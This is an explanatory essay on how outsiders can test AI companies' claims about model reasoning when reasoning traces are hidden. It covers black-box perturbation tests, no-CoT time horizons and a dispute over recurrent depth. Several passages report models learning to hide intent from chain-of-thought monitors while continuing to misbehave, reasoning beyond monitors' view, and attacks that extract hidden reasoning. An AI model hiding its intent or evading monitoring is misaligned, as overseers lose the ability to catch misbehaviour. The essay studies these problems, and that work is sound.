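# Checking AI reasoning claims when the computation is hidden

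## What companies claim about AI reasoning and what they keep hidden

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out intermediate work before it gives its final answer. OpenAI popularized the idea with o1 in September 2024, and by 2026 the most capable models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all work this way. These companies say their models solve hard problems by decomposition, working out intermediate results and using them to reach the answer. This is a process claim, meaning a claim about how a model reaches its answers rather than how often they are right. Companies make many process claims but withhold most of what an outsider would need to check them, so a customer typically sees only the question, the answer and perhaps a short summary of the reasoning.

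A summer 2026 thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Codex, I miss the reasoning summaries*, gives an example. A developer asked GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, to find the one counterfeit among twelve coins in three weighings on a balance and say whether it was heavy or light. The model produced 2,588 tokens (words or parts of words) of hidden reasoning, and the developer received the solution, the token count and a four-part summary. In Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, the summary for the same puzzle contained only headings such as "Analyzing second weighing outcomes for 12-coin puzzle". Nothing the developer received shows whether the model worked out the strategy or recalled it. The puzzle appears in many puzzle books, so the model could have learned the whole solution in training.

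### How a language model produces an answer

To run a language model, software splits the text into tokens and turns each token into a list of numbers. These numbers go through a stack of layers, each of which multiplies and adds the numbers it receives and passes the results to the next. The multipliers, called weights, are set during training and stay the same for every user and question. The numbers that the layers compute are called activations, and they vary with the input. After the last layer, the model outputs a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one. Each run from input to next token is called a forward pass. To get a second token, the software adds the first to the input and runs the model again.

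A forward pass has a limited number of layers, which limits how many operations can build on one another. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) calls this limit the model's depth and points out that even today's leading models cannot solve a complex problem in one pass. A model gets round the limit by writing down an intermediate result, which becomes part of the input to the next forward pass. The text it writes for itself this way is its chain of thought, and a reasoning trace is the complete, unedited chain of thought from one answer.

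Writing tokens before answering lets a network run a much longer sequence of operations in which each depends on the one before, without any change to its weights. If a network of 100 layers (a round figure, for illustration) answers at once, the longest such sequence is 100 layers. If it first writes 2,588 tokens, as in the coin puzzle, the sequence can run through 2,589 forward passes, or 258,900 layers.

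Test-time compute is the computation used to answer a question, as opposed to training the model. Developers can increase it by having the model produce a longer chain of thought, or by having it attempt the same question many times and then choosing among the results. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the announcement of o1, gave figures for both on the AIME, a 15-question exam for the strongest high-school mathematicians in the United States. GPT-4o, an earlier model without the new training, solved 12% of the problems on average. o1 solved 74% with one attempt per problem, 83% using the consensus of 64 attempts, and 93% when a separate scoring function ranked 1,000 attempts.

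### Four kinds of claim

Those AIME figures are claims about how often the model answers correctly. Anyone with the questions, the correct answers and access to the model can repeat the test, so accuracy claims are the easiest kind to check from outside.

Disclosing how much computation a model used can make its score much more informative. OpenAI disclosed that going from 74% to 93% took a thousand attempts per problem. The 93% would have been accurate without that disclosure, but readers could not have guessed how many attempts it required.

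Companies also make claims about how their models reason. OpenAI wrote that o1 "learns to break down tricky steps into simpler ones". Its current developer guide describes its models as using hidden tokens to break down the prompt and consider several approaches. Google tells developers who use its Gemini 3 models that the summaries let them see how the model "broke down the task". Anthropic's *Thinking*, the guide for developers who use Claude, gives the fullest description, in which Claude restates the problem, tries approaches, checks intermediate results and drops the approaches that fail. An accuracy score doesn't establish any of these claims, because a model could reach the correct answers in some other way.

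A process claim can be true of a model in general but false for a particular answer. "Learns to break down tricky steps" describes a tendency, and a model with that tendency may still have recalled the solution to the twelve-coin puzzle. Results from many problems can provide evidence of the tendency, but evidence about how the model reached one answer has to come from the computation behind that answer, which the customer doesn't get.

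The last kind of claim is about where the steps take place. A model might break a problem down in text, where a person could in principle read the steps, or inside the network, where they exist only as activations. "The model reasons step by step" would be true in either case. The difference matters a great deal for safety, because developers read chains of thought (or have other models read them) to catch misbehaviour, and they can't catch it this way in steps that never become text. Hashim reports that researchers call such unwritten reasoning "neuralese", and that many of them dread it.

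### What an outsider may not get to see

The reasoning trace is the most obvious thing companies hide, but they reveal more about its length. OpenAI and Google report the number of tokens in the hidden trace as a separate figure, and Anthropic includes them in the output total that it bills. Customers cannot check these counts because the full text is hidden. Anthropic warns customers that the billed token count will not match the text they see, since it charges for the full reasoning and shows at most a summary.

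The number of parallel attempts is harder to find out. OpenAI did describe its procedure when it entered a version of o1 in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students. The system sampled many candidate programs for each problem and used a selection strategy to choose the 50 it was allowed to submit. It scored 213 points. OpenAI calculated that choosing randomly among the candidates would have scored 156, so more than a quarter of the score came from the selection strategy. Customers are rarely told this much about their own requests. In "pro" mode, OpenAI bills for the total model work behind an answer, so customers can't tell from the total whether the model made one long attempt or several shorter ones.

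The selection strategy in the olympiad was part of the software around the model. So are the tools a model can call, such as web search or a program that runs code. If a search engine supplied the hard step, the system solved the problem, but the network did not work out that step. An outsider who cannot see which tools ran may credit the wrong component.

Companies also don't disclose the architecture, including the number of layers and whether the network runs some of them more than once in a forward pass. Repeating layers in this way is called recurrent depth, and it is at the centre of the 2026 dispute over OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Only those who hold the weights can inspect the activations.

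Training history is the least visible item. If a company rewarded traces during training for looking orderly, the model would write orderly traces whether or not they reflected how it found its answers, and a reader could not detect this from the traces. Some experimental evidence supports this worry. In 2025 research on monitoring, OpenAI found that when it applied strong supervision directly to the chain of thought, models could learn to hide their intent and keep misbehaving. The experiment concerned cheating on tasks, not tidy-looking mathematics, but if training can remove a stated intent to cheat from a trace, it can presumably also add a neat derivation.

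### How the traces went out of view

In 2022, researchers at Google Brain and the University of Tokyo found that adding "Let's think step by step" to a prompt greatly improved scores on mathematics tests, according to *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent* (2025), a post from the Social Science Research Council. The steps appeared in the model's ordinary output, where the user could read them, so there was not yet any separate reasoning to hide.

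OpenAI trained o1 to write such steps by itself and hid them from users. People using ChatGPT saw a summary written by a model. Developers who used o1 through the API, the interface for software, paid for every hidden token and at first did not get even the summary. On the day of release, the developer Simon Willison wrote in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models* (2024) that, for someone who builds on these models, hiding how a complex prompt was evaluated "feels like a big step backwards".

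For a few months in 2025, the trend toward hiding reasoning seemed to reverse. In January, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which showed every user its full reasoning trace. The feature was popular enough to put pressure on Western companies. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February, also returned its full reasoning. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) uses it as the example of a model that shows its reasoning.

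Companies then restricted access to reasoning traces again. Anthropic switched to summaries for the Claude 4 models, to prevent misuse according to its *Extended thinking* guide. Some customers could still get full traces by contacting their account team, according to AWS's *Extended thinking*, the corresponding guide from Amazon's cloud service. Google removed raw traces from AI Studio, its site for developers, in the same year. Developers protested in a forum thread titled *Massive Regression*, where a member of Google's team conceded that raw thoughts might well become "a critical requirement of all AI systems" in the long term.

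In August 2025, OpenAI released the gpt-oss models, which have readable traces and weights that anyone can download. But OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* (2025) told developers not to show the traces to end users, because they might contain harmful material or reveal the developer's own instructions to the model.

By the autumn of 2026 the three companies had arrived at much the same practice for the models they sell.

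| Company | Raw trace | Summary | Hidden tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Never shown | On request; some models may require the customer to verify its organisation first | Counted separately, billed as output |
| Anthropic | No setting returns it | Off by default on newer models; a different model writes it | Billed in full within the output total |
| Google (Gemini 3) | Not returned | On request | Counted separately, billed in full |

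Companies often send customers the reasoning trace in encrypted form. Claude's answers can include an encrypted copy of the full reasoning, which the customer's software sends back unchanged so that the model can continue where it left off. OpenAI and Google do something similar. The customer stores and pays for the reasoning but cannot read it. Asking the model to repeat its reasoning in the answer may not help, because on several recent Claude models such a request can end in a refusal, which Anthropic labels "reasoning_extraction".

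### The companies' reasons and the critics' answer

When it introduced o1, OpenAI named three considerations: user experience, competitive advantage and the wish to keep the chain of thought useful for monitoring.

The argument about competitive advantage has since grown into a much larger one about distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another. Distillation lets a rival acquire abilities without paying for the research behind them, and perhaps without copying the safeguards. Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), an issue brief from an industry body, identifies chains of thought as a prime target because they reflect how a model reaches an answer. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* (September 2026) describes operators who had been manipulating the company's models into reproducing hidden reasoning since early July. Anthropic's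 *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) gives an early estimate that new methods had cut the data harvested from Claude by around 90 to 99%.

OpenAI published the most specific evidence in November, in *Combatting adversarial distillation*. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that the company trained student models on coding and defensive security work, and that those that learned from exact traces did better than those that learned from summaries. In OpenAI's attack tests, attempts to extract protected reasoning succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra.

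The student experiment weakens the case for using summaries to understand a model's method. Hiding the trace offers protection only because the summary leaves things out, and some of what it leaves out is evidently useful for solving problems. An outsider who relies on the summary to learn how the model solved a problem is likely to be missing the same material.

Logan Kilpatrick of Google said in VentureBeat's *Google's Gemini transparency cut leaves enterprise developers debugging blind* that very few people read the thoughts in the Gemini app and that hiding them made the product cleaner. That is a fair reason to hide them by default, but it does not explain why developers who ask for the reasoning trace should not have it. Kilpatrick granted that some uses require it.

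The most interesting argument for hiding the chain of thought is about monitoring. OpenAI reasoned that a chain of thought is worth monitoring only if the model can write it freely, so the company must not train it to comply with policy or please users. The trace may then contain things the company does not want to show. This does not strictly require secrecy, since a company can publish a trace and still refrain from training on anyone's reaction to it. The argument is stronger when it is about incentives. Once customers and journalists can read the traces, every embarrassing one gives the company a reason to clean up the next model's, and a company might prefer to avoid that temptation. Nobody has measured how strong the temptation is, and DeepSeek was willing to publish its traces despite it.

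Critics mostly speak for people who have to rely on the output. O'Shei argues that users pay for the reasoning and need it to notice when an autonomous process is going wrong, because the chain of thought, though not always reliable, is often the first sign of trouble. *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent* adds that outsiders have no tool for checking how faithful a summary is to its trace. It proposes graduated access, with full traces for businesses in critical applications, sufficient data for safety researchers and auditable records for regulators. Graduated access seems the right thing to ask for. Copying, clutter and embarrassment are reasons to keep traces from the general public, but they are much weaker reasons to keep them from a few examiners under a duty of confidence. Even then, a leak would be damaging.

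### One answer from three processes

Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, and it replies "Austin". The question has two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. The model could have produced the reply in at least three ways.

The model could have written out the steps. In that case, the hidden trace contains a sentence like "Dallas is in Texas," the word "Texas" becomes part of the input, and a later forward pass goes from Texas to Austin.

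The model could have taken the same steps without writing them. Within a single forward pass, earlier layers produce activations that represent Texas, and later layers combine these with the request for a capital.

Or the model may have used no intermediate steps. If its training text linked Dallas, "state capital" and Austin often enough, the weights may lead straight from the question to the answer without using Texas at all, as they lead from "two times two" to "four".

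All three routes end in "Austin", and for that reason the answer is worthless as evidence about which one the model took. Bayes' rule makes this exact. Let W, I and R stand for written steps, internal steps and recall, and suppose that these are the only candidates and that each yields the right answer with probability 1. Then

P(W | Austin) = P(W) × 1 / (P(W) × 1 + P(I) × 1 + P(R) × 1) = P(W),

because the three prior probabilities add up to 1. The same holds for I and R. Whatever someone believed about the model's method before asking, they should believe afterwards. Asking again changes nothing, and neither do a thousand more questions of the same sort, so long as all three routes would get them right.

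The limited information that companies release helps a little. A count of zero hidden tokens would rule out a written trace but leave the other two routes open. A positive count doesn't show that the model broke the question into steps. The sample response in OpenAI's guide answers a request for the capital of France, and the summary of the hidden reasoning contains no step towards Paris. It describes the answer as a well-known fact and then mentions adding a touch of the city's charm. Even a full trace containing "Dallas is in Texas" would prove only that the model wrote the sentence, since the weights might have led to "Austin" without it.

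The obvious experiment is to turn off the written reasoning and check whether the model still gives the same answer. Customers cannot do this with several leading models. OpenAI rejects the setting for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, and Anthropic rejects it for Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5. To tell the three routes apart in those models, outsiders have to start by changing the questions.

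## What a model's answers reveal about its method

An outsider can't tell from the answer "Austin" which method the model used on the question about Dallas, because written steps, internal steps and recall all lead to it. To learn more, the outsider needs questions on which the three methods would probably give different answers. Researchers call this black-box testing because the examiner can only send inputs and read outputs.

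Suppose an examiner considers written steps, internal steps and recall equally likely, and asks a question the model cannot have seen before. Assume a model that takes steps, written or internal, answers correctly 90% of the time, and a model that relies on recall does so 10% of the time. A right answer lowers the probability of recall from 33% to 0.1 / (0.9 + 0.9 + 0.1), or about 5%. The examiner then asks another new question and forbids the model to write anything before its answer. If a model that depends on written steps now succeeds only 10% of the time, and the other rates stay the same, then after a second right answer the probabilities are 89% for internal steps, 10% for written steps and 1% for recall.

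However, the conclusion depends on the 90% and 10% figures, which the examiner made up. If the "new" question was in the training data, recall would succeed far more than 10% of the time, and right answers would be much weaker evidence against recall. Most of the work in designing a black-box test is making such assumptions believable.

### Changing the names and numbers

The twelve-coin puzzle becomes impossible with a thirteenth coin. Two weighings have nine possible outcomes, so the first weighing must leave at most nine possibilities. If it puts five or more coins on each side and the balance tilts, at least ten remain, because any coin on the low side may be heavy and any coin on the high side may be light. If it puts four or fewer on each side and they balance, at least ten also remain, because at least five coins are left over and each may be heavy or light. A model that responds to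 thirteen coins with a version of the published solution has most likely recalled it.

Most published tests alter school mathematics problems instead, because a program can mark the answers. *Fragile Reasoning* (2026) uses 677 pairs, each containing a problem from GSM8K, a widely used set of grade-school word problems, and a variant of it. About half the variants rename the characters, and the rest change the format of the numbers, such as "5 dollars" for "$5". The paper counts a "flip" when a model gets the original right and the variant wrong. Counting only flips exaggerates fragility, because an unreliable model will also get some variants right after missing the original, so a fair comparison has to count both.

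Changing the names in a problem doesn't change the correct answer, so a model that has memorized the answer may still produce it. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) therefore uses two kinds of variant, one that rewords the problem and one that changes the numbers and the answer. A model that relies on a memorized answer should still get the reworded problem right but fail when the numbers change.

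A model may also have memorized the method, which would let it solve the same problem with new numbers. To detect this, an examiner has to change the problem so that the method no longer works. For *MATH-Perturb* (2025), twelve graduate-level experts prepared a simple and a hard alteration of each of 279 of the hardest problems in a standard mathematics benchmark. It is debatable how much a failure on the hard version should count against a company's claim, because applying a memorized procedure to new numbers is still solving the problem by decomposition.

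The most informative errors are answers that would be correct for a different question. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) tested models on 149 altered versions of familiar puzzles. The older GPT-4o, which does not reason before answering, solved 30%. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, did better but still solved only 60%. It solved 48 puzzles that GPT-4o missed, while GPT-4o solved three that o3 missed, so reasoning evidently helped.

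A fall in accuracy can also have nothing to do with memory. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) altered AIME problems in 13 ways. All the models did fairly well when the words changed, but models with downloadable weights did much worse when the text had a distorted structure or a visual encoding, and some fell to zero. Most of the leading commercial models held up, with the exception of Claude Opus 4.6, which had an average drop of 52%. It is more likely that Opus 4.6 had trouble reading the altered text than that it recalls its AIME answers while its closest rivals work theirs out. A model that can't read a question will fail it whatever method it normally uses.

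Changing problems by increasing amounts helps to separate these explanations. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) applies seven kinds of change, at up to five strengths, to the same 100 problems and records how each model fails as well as how often. Memorization is a plausible cause if accuracy falls at the mildest change of numbers, but a poor explanation if accuracy falls only when the text is barely legible.

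### Testing each step separately

An examiner can also break a question into steps, ask for each step on its own, and compare the results with the score on the whole question. Suppose a question has three steps and a model gets each of them right 90% of the time. If the model solves the whole question by taking those steps, and success at one step has no bearing on success at another, it should score

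0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729,

or about 73%.

If the model scored 85% instead, that would suggest that it sometimes reaches the answer without going through all three steps. A model would score 85% if it recalled 45% of the answers outright and took all three steps on the rest, provided its errors at each step were independent. But a model that recalled nothing could also score 85% if its errors fell mostly on the same questions. Since each step fails on 10% of questions, a model that takes all three steps every time can score anywhere from 70%, if the failures never overlap, to 90%, if they all fall on the same questions.

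A score of 50% would suggest a problem in combining the steps. The model might lose an intermediate result or pass it on in the wrong form. It might also not use these steps at all, or it might use them but make more mistakes on each one within a long problem than when given that step alone.

Even a score of exactly 73% would not prove that the model uses the steps. A model that had memorized 73% of the answers but could not combine steps would score the same.

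The comparison is more useful when made question by question. If the steps are independent, the model would fail at least one of the three on about 27% of the questions. If it still answers most of those questions correctly, it probably did not reach the answers through the steps it failed. This is evidence only against the examiner's way of dividing the question, since the model may have divided it differently. Because models can give different answers on different attempts, the examiner needs to ask for each step several times before concluding that the model can't do it.

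### Adding steps one at a time

An examiner can also make a question longer instead of taking it apart. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, did this with questions such as "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" The answer takes two steps, or hops, from Tesla to 86 and from 86 to radon. Very little text would mention Tesla and radon together, compared with the plenty that mentions Dallas and Austin, so a right answer is much less likely to come from recall.

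In Greenblatt's *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* (2026), models had to answer without writing any steps. Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of two-hop questions and 34% of three-hop questions correctly. Claude Opus 4 got 31% and 7%, and the much older GPT-4 got 10% and 4%. On four-hop questions, every model was at or near chance.

Greenblatt took some care to exclude shortcuts. For each type of question, always giving the most common answer would be right less than 5% of the time. The questions also avoid phrases like "17th US president", which appears so often with Andrew Johnson in text that the model hardly has to look anything up. With these precautions, Gemini 3 Pro's 60% score on two-hop questions is good evidence that it can take steps it does not write.

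Gemini 3 Pro scored 60% on two-hop questions. If every hop were equally hard and independent, that would imply 77% accuracy per hop and 46% on three-hop questions, but it scored 34%. The same calculation predicts 17% for Opus 4, which scored 7%. One would expect such shortfalls if the network had too few layers left for the third hop, but the three-hop questions may also just use more obscure facts, such as the day of the month on which an award winner was born.

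Another of Greenblatt's experiments separates the two explanations. Greenblatt gave Claude Opus 4.5 tables of all the facts it needed, so it only had to look up one entry after another. With the material repeated in the prompt, Opus 4.5 answered every two-hop and three-hop question correctly and more than 75% of those with four hops. It could therefore chain at least three lookups without writing out the steps, and it probably struggled with the ordinary questions because it had trouble retrieving the facts.

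The surest way to keep a model from recalling an answer is to ask about invented facts. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni et al., 2024) gave GPT-4o and a small open model extra training on invented facts, then asked questions that required combining two facts. The models failed when both facts were invented but succeeded when one was real. No text contained these combinations, so the successes are about as close to proof of internal steps as answers alone can provide. The failures are harder to interpret because, as Greenblatt points out, models seem to handle facts from such late training differently from facts they learned in their original training. A model that fails to combine two invented facts might therefore still combine two real ones.

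### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), an Apple paper whose argument about what models' failures show reached the newspapers in June 2025, tested reasoning models including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini on four puzzles. The researchers chose puzzles partly because they suspected that models had already seen the standard mathematics exams. Models had done worse on AIME 2025 than on AIME 2024, even though people had done better.

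The best known of the puzzles is the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. Solving it with n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so the examiner can make it harder by adding disks. In Checker Jumping, red and blue pieces in a row have to change places. In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of blocks. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. A simulator checked every move.

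"The Illusion of Thinking" tested reasoning models on puzzles of increasing size. Accuracy fell as the puzzles grew and collapsed to nearly zero beyond a certain size. On the Tower of Hanoi, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was almost perfect with five disks and began to fail at around eight. The models also wrote less reasoning as they approached their limits, although they had plenty of tokens left. Including the algorithm in the prompt did not help. The paper concludes that the models fail to develop general problem-solving ability.

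Shojaee and colleagues' most suggestive result about method is a comparison between puzzles. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could make about 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi, but it failed a River Crossing puzzle with three pairs, which can be solved in 11 moves. The researchers thought that large River Crossing puzzles were probably rare on the web, and therefore rare in the model's training data. If so, the model's success depended more on familiarity with the puzzle than on the number of steps.

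Lawsen (2025) replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which credits Claude Opus with most of the writing. One of its two main objections was that the Apple team had marked models as failing River Crossing puzzles that have no solution, namely those with six or more pairs and a boat for three. The objection is correct and invalidates the results for those sizes. It does not affect the comparison above, because three pairs can cross in the boat for two that Apple specified.

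The other objection, that models ran out of room to write their answers or stopped early to save space, is less convincing. One model had written that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". But Lawsen allows ten tokens per move, so the 255 moves for eight disks need about 2,550 tokens. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had 64,000, enough for twelve disks. Lawsen acknowledges that the collapse came well before the limit, and suggests that models misjudge how much they can write.

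Lawsen also asked several models to write a program that solves the 15-disk puzzle, instead of listing the moves. In a small number of trials, they nearly always succeeded. This shows that the models had the algorithm, but they could have recalled the whole program, since Tower of Hanoi is a stock example in programming textbooks.

*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) tested both objections on Gemini 2.5 Pro. On the Tower of Hanoi, the model had to give only a few moves at a time, so length could not be the problem, but it still began to struggle at around eight disks. On River Crossing, the model received only solvable puzzles and managed up to 100 pairs with a boat for four. It had more trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where far fewer sequences of moves work. The collapse was therefore largely an artefact on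 River Crossing, but it was real on the Tower of Hanoi.

Even a real collapse in accuracy is weak evidence that a model isn't reasoning. Suppose a model follows the right procedure but has a 1 in 200 chance of getting each move wrong, and a single mistake spoils the solution. Its chance of reaching a correct solution is 0.995 raised to the number of moves.

| Disks | Moves | Chance of no mistakes |
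|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 86% |
| 7 | 127 | 53% |
| 8 | 255 | 28% |
| 9 | 511 | 8% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.6% |

This looks much like the collapse in the Apple paper, although the model's method never changes. A constant rate of mistakes does not explain why Claude 3.7 Sonnet made its first mistake within 50 moves with twelve disks but got past 100 moves with ten, or why the reasoning got shorter.

The type of mistake matters too. *LEAD* (2026) found that the errors of o4-mini, another OpenAI model, were mostly wrong moves on the Tower of Hanoi. In most of its errors on Checker Jumping, the model chose a correct move but wrote down the resulting position incorrectly, typically in long runs of pieces of the same colour. Such copying errors provide little evidence about whether the model can plan.

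Later models got further. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025), GPT-5-mini solved 73% of a set of Tower of Hanoi puzzles by itself. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that solved the puzzle with 20 disks, getting all 1,048,575 moves right. The system asked a model for one move at a time and took votes among repeated answers, and fairly small models without reasoning training were enough. It solved the puzzle by decomposition, but nobody could have told from the list of moves that people had designed the decomposition and ordinary software had carried it out.

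High scores, like low ones, don't show which method a model used. *From Pixels to BFS* (2026) gave models pictures of mazes, and GPT-5.5 solved 15% of them with reasoning turned off, 92% with a low reasoning setting and 96% with a medium one. The hidden reasoning clearly raised the scores. But high accuracy does not imply visual planning, a point made in the paper's subtitle, because a model could convert the picture into a text grid and search it square by square.

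### How long a task can a model do without writing?

The gap between 15% and 92% shows why researchers want to know what a model can do without writing out steps. They call this no-CoT reasoning, and anyone who monitors a model through its chain of thought (CoT) will miss it. They measure it by the no-CoT time horizon, the time a person would need for tasks that the model solves half the time without written steps.

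The method comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models and first used it on models that were free to reason. The researcher collects tasks of very different lengths and finds out how long each takes a skilled person. The model attempts every task, and the researcher marks each attempt as a success or a failure. A curve then relates the chance of success to the time the person needed. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the formula as

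p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t))).

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time a person takes to do the task, h is the time horizon and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The fitted values of h and β are those that make the observed successes and failures most probable. When t equals h, the exponent is zero, so p is one half.

With natural logarithms, the formula simplifies to p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β). A model with a horizon of 3.5 minutes and, for simplicity, a β of 1 should solve 78% of one-minute problems, 50% of 3.5-minute problems, 33% of seven-minute problems and 9% of 35-minute problems. The model can therefore solve some problems longer than its horizon, and it is not always reliable on shorter ones. Its expected success rate reaches 80% only on problems that take about 52 seconds or less.

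On 26 December 2025, Greenblatt reported in *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)* that Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 3.5 minutes on competition mathematics, and estimated that this horizon had been doubling every nine months. A companion post, *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* (2025), describes the 907 problems and how Greenblatt kept the models from writing steps. He told them to give only the number and, for Claude models, also began the response with "Answer:" so that the answer had to come next.

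Opus 4.5 solved about half the problems in the three-to-four-minute range. It correctly found that police can handcuff the eight tentacles of an octopus in pairs in 105 ways, but it gave a wrong answer when asked how many three-digit palindromes are multiples of 11 (there are eight).

Opus 4.5's accuracy rose from 45% to 51% when Greenblatt added useless text, the numbers from 1 to 300, after the problem. Repeating the problem five times had the same effect. When the instructions mentioned the extra numbers but Greenblatt left them out, accuracy was only 46%, so the wording of the instructions did not cause the gain. The network runs on every token of the prompt, and it can evidently use the extra positions to work on the problem. Forbidding written steps therefore does not fix the amount of computation the model can do before it answers.

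In 2026, Ward, Gould and Woodruff announced a much larger study, *Think Fast*, in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It covers 14 leading models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5, and more than 30,000 questions from 43 benchmarks in areas including mathematics, coding, general knowledge and spotting sabotage. GPT-5.5 had the longest horizon, at just over three minutes. Horizons had doubled about every 373 days since 2019, with a 95% interval of 167 to 691 days.

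Horizons have grown about twice as fast when models can write out their reasoning as when they cannot, doubling every 182 days on software tasks. The two trends were similar until GPT-4 and then diverged. Ward and colleagues infer that most of the progress since GPT-4 came from written reasoning. This supports the companies' general claim that their models depend on working through steps in text, but it does not show how a model reached any particular answer.

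If the trend continued, the no-CoT horizon would reach about seven minutes by 2028 and 25 minutes by 2030. At the slow end of the interval, it would still reach almost ten minutes by 2030. Ward and colleagues think three minutes might be enough for a model to decide whether it is being tested or whether to comply with an instruction, but probably not to plan a long deception. They expect 25 minutes to allow much more. The forecast already looks too low, because GPT-6 Astra seems to have jumped well above the trend within months.

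### What can distort the time horizon

A time horizon of three minutes does not mean that the model did three minutes' worth of reasoning, since it may have done none if it had memorized the answers.

Greenblatt checks for memorization by testing whether a model does worse on harder problems, as it would if it were working out the answers. On past AIME problems and two other well-known sets, Opus 4.5 answered 80 to 90% correctly without written steps, and it did about as well on the hard problems as on the easy ones. Greenblatt therefore put together a new set, mostly from American middle-school contests and obscure Hungarian competitions, on which accuracy did fall with difficulty. The check works less well when a model has memorized only some of the answers, since its accuracy on the rest can still make overall accuracy fall with difficulty. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that some of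 their questions test factual recall, and they keep their data private so that future models can't train on it.

Statistical shortcuts are harder to detect. A person may need three minutes to eliminate the wrong options in a multiple-choice question, while a model may pick the right one because of how it is worded. The model would then get credit for three minutes of reasoning it did not do. Correcting for random guessing does not solve this, because a shortcut scores better than chance.

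The human times are also uncertain. Greenblatt had no people to time, so Opus 4.5 estimated how long each problem would take a typical AIME qualifier. Ward and colleagues had measured times for some benchmarks, ran small trials for others, and used estimates from Claude Opus 4.7 for the rest. If a model tends to underestimate human times for problems that are easy for it, its estimates will distort the curve. Reassuringly, Ward and colleagues found roughly the same trend when they used only questions with measured human times.

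They also measured difficulty without using human times. They let o3-mini try each question eight times and took the smallest number of reasoning tokens that led to a right answer. On this scale, GPT-5.5 reached about 1,500 tokens, and the horizon doubled every 437 days. The two measures agree fairly well on the rate of growth, but both use the same questions and answers, so memorized answers would inflate both.

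Real measurements are noisy as well. METR estimates that one person's time on a task is usually within a factor of three of the true figure, and that a researcher's guess is usually within a factor of four. The shape of the fitted curve can also change the estimate in unexpected ways. When METR changed Claude Opus 4.6's results so that it had no failures on tasks under 15 minutes, its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, because the fitted curve became steeper and crossed 50% sooner. These figures come from tests in which the model could reason freely, but the no-CoT studies fit the same kind of curve. GPT-5.5's three-minute horizon has a 95% interval from under a minute to about an hour. The yearly doubling is a more reliable result than any single model's horizon.

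Finally, the test works only if the model answers without reasoning, and Gemini 3 Pro has no setting that turns reasoning off. Greenblatt instead showed it 20 examples of immediate answers, wrote the start of its response, and marked any response wrong if it included reasoning. This scoring can understate the model's ability, which may explain why its arithmetic score fell from 53% to 32% when Greenblatt added filler, even though filler had helped it on competition problems. The test could also overstate the model's ability by counting an answer as unaided when the model had worked it out in hidden text. Greenblatt used Gemini through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to AI companies, and could not rule out that the model sometimes reasoned and OpenRouter failed to return the reasoning.

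## The dispute over hidden reasoning in GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026, British government testers estimated that OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Astra, had a no-CoT time horizon of 31 minutes on competition mathematics. The figure for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, was less than four minutes. In the same week, a report claimed that OpenAI had changed the network's design so that it could do more computation before it has to write. Whether the design change caused the increase is still disputed, and outsiders have had to rely on test scores, press statements and a single ratio.

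### From the first report to the November study

On 1 September, two days before the release, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* described a technique that had improved the model's performance but would also make it reveal less of its thinking. According to Hashim, an anonymous source with knowledge of Astra's development identified the technique as recurrent depth. Recurrent depth runs some of a network's layers more than once, so the network can do more computation on a problem before it outputs any text. It is commercially attractive because it gets more performance from a smaller, cheaper model.

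The news alarmed safety researchers. Ryan Greenblatt wrote that, if true, it "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step* (Kahn, 2026) quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, who thought the company seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Several other experts told Kahn they worried less about Astra itself than about the precedent, because competitors might copy the technique and take it further until nobody could read their models' reasoning.

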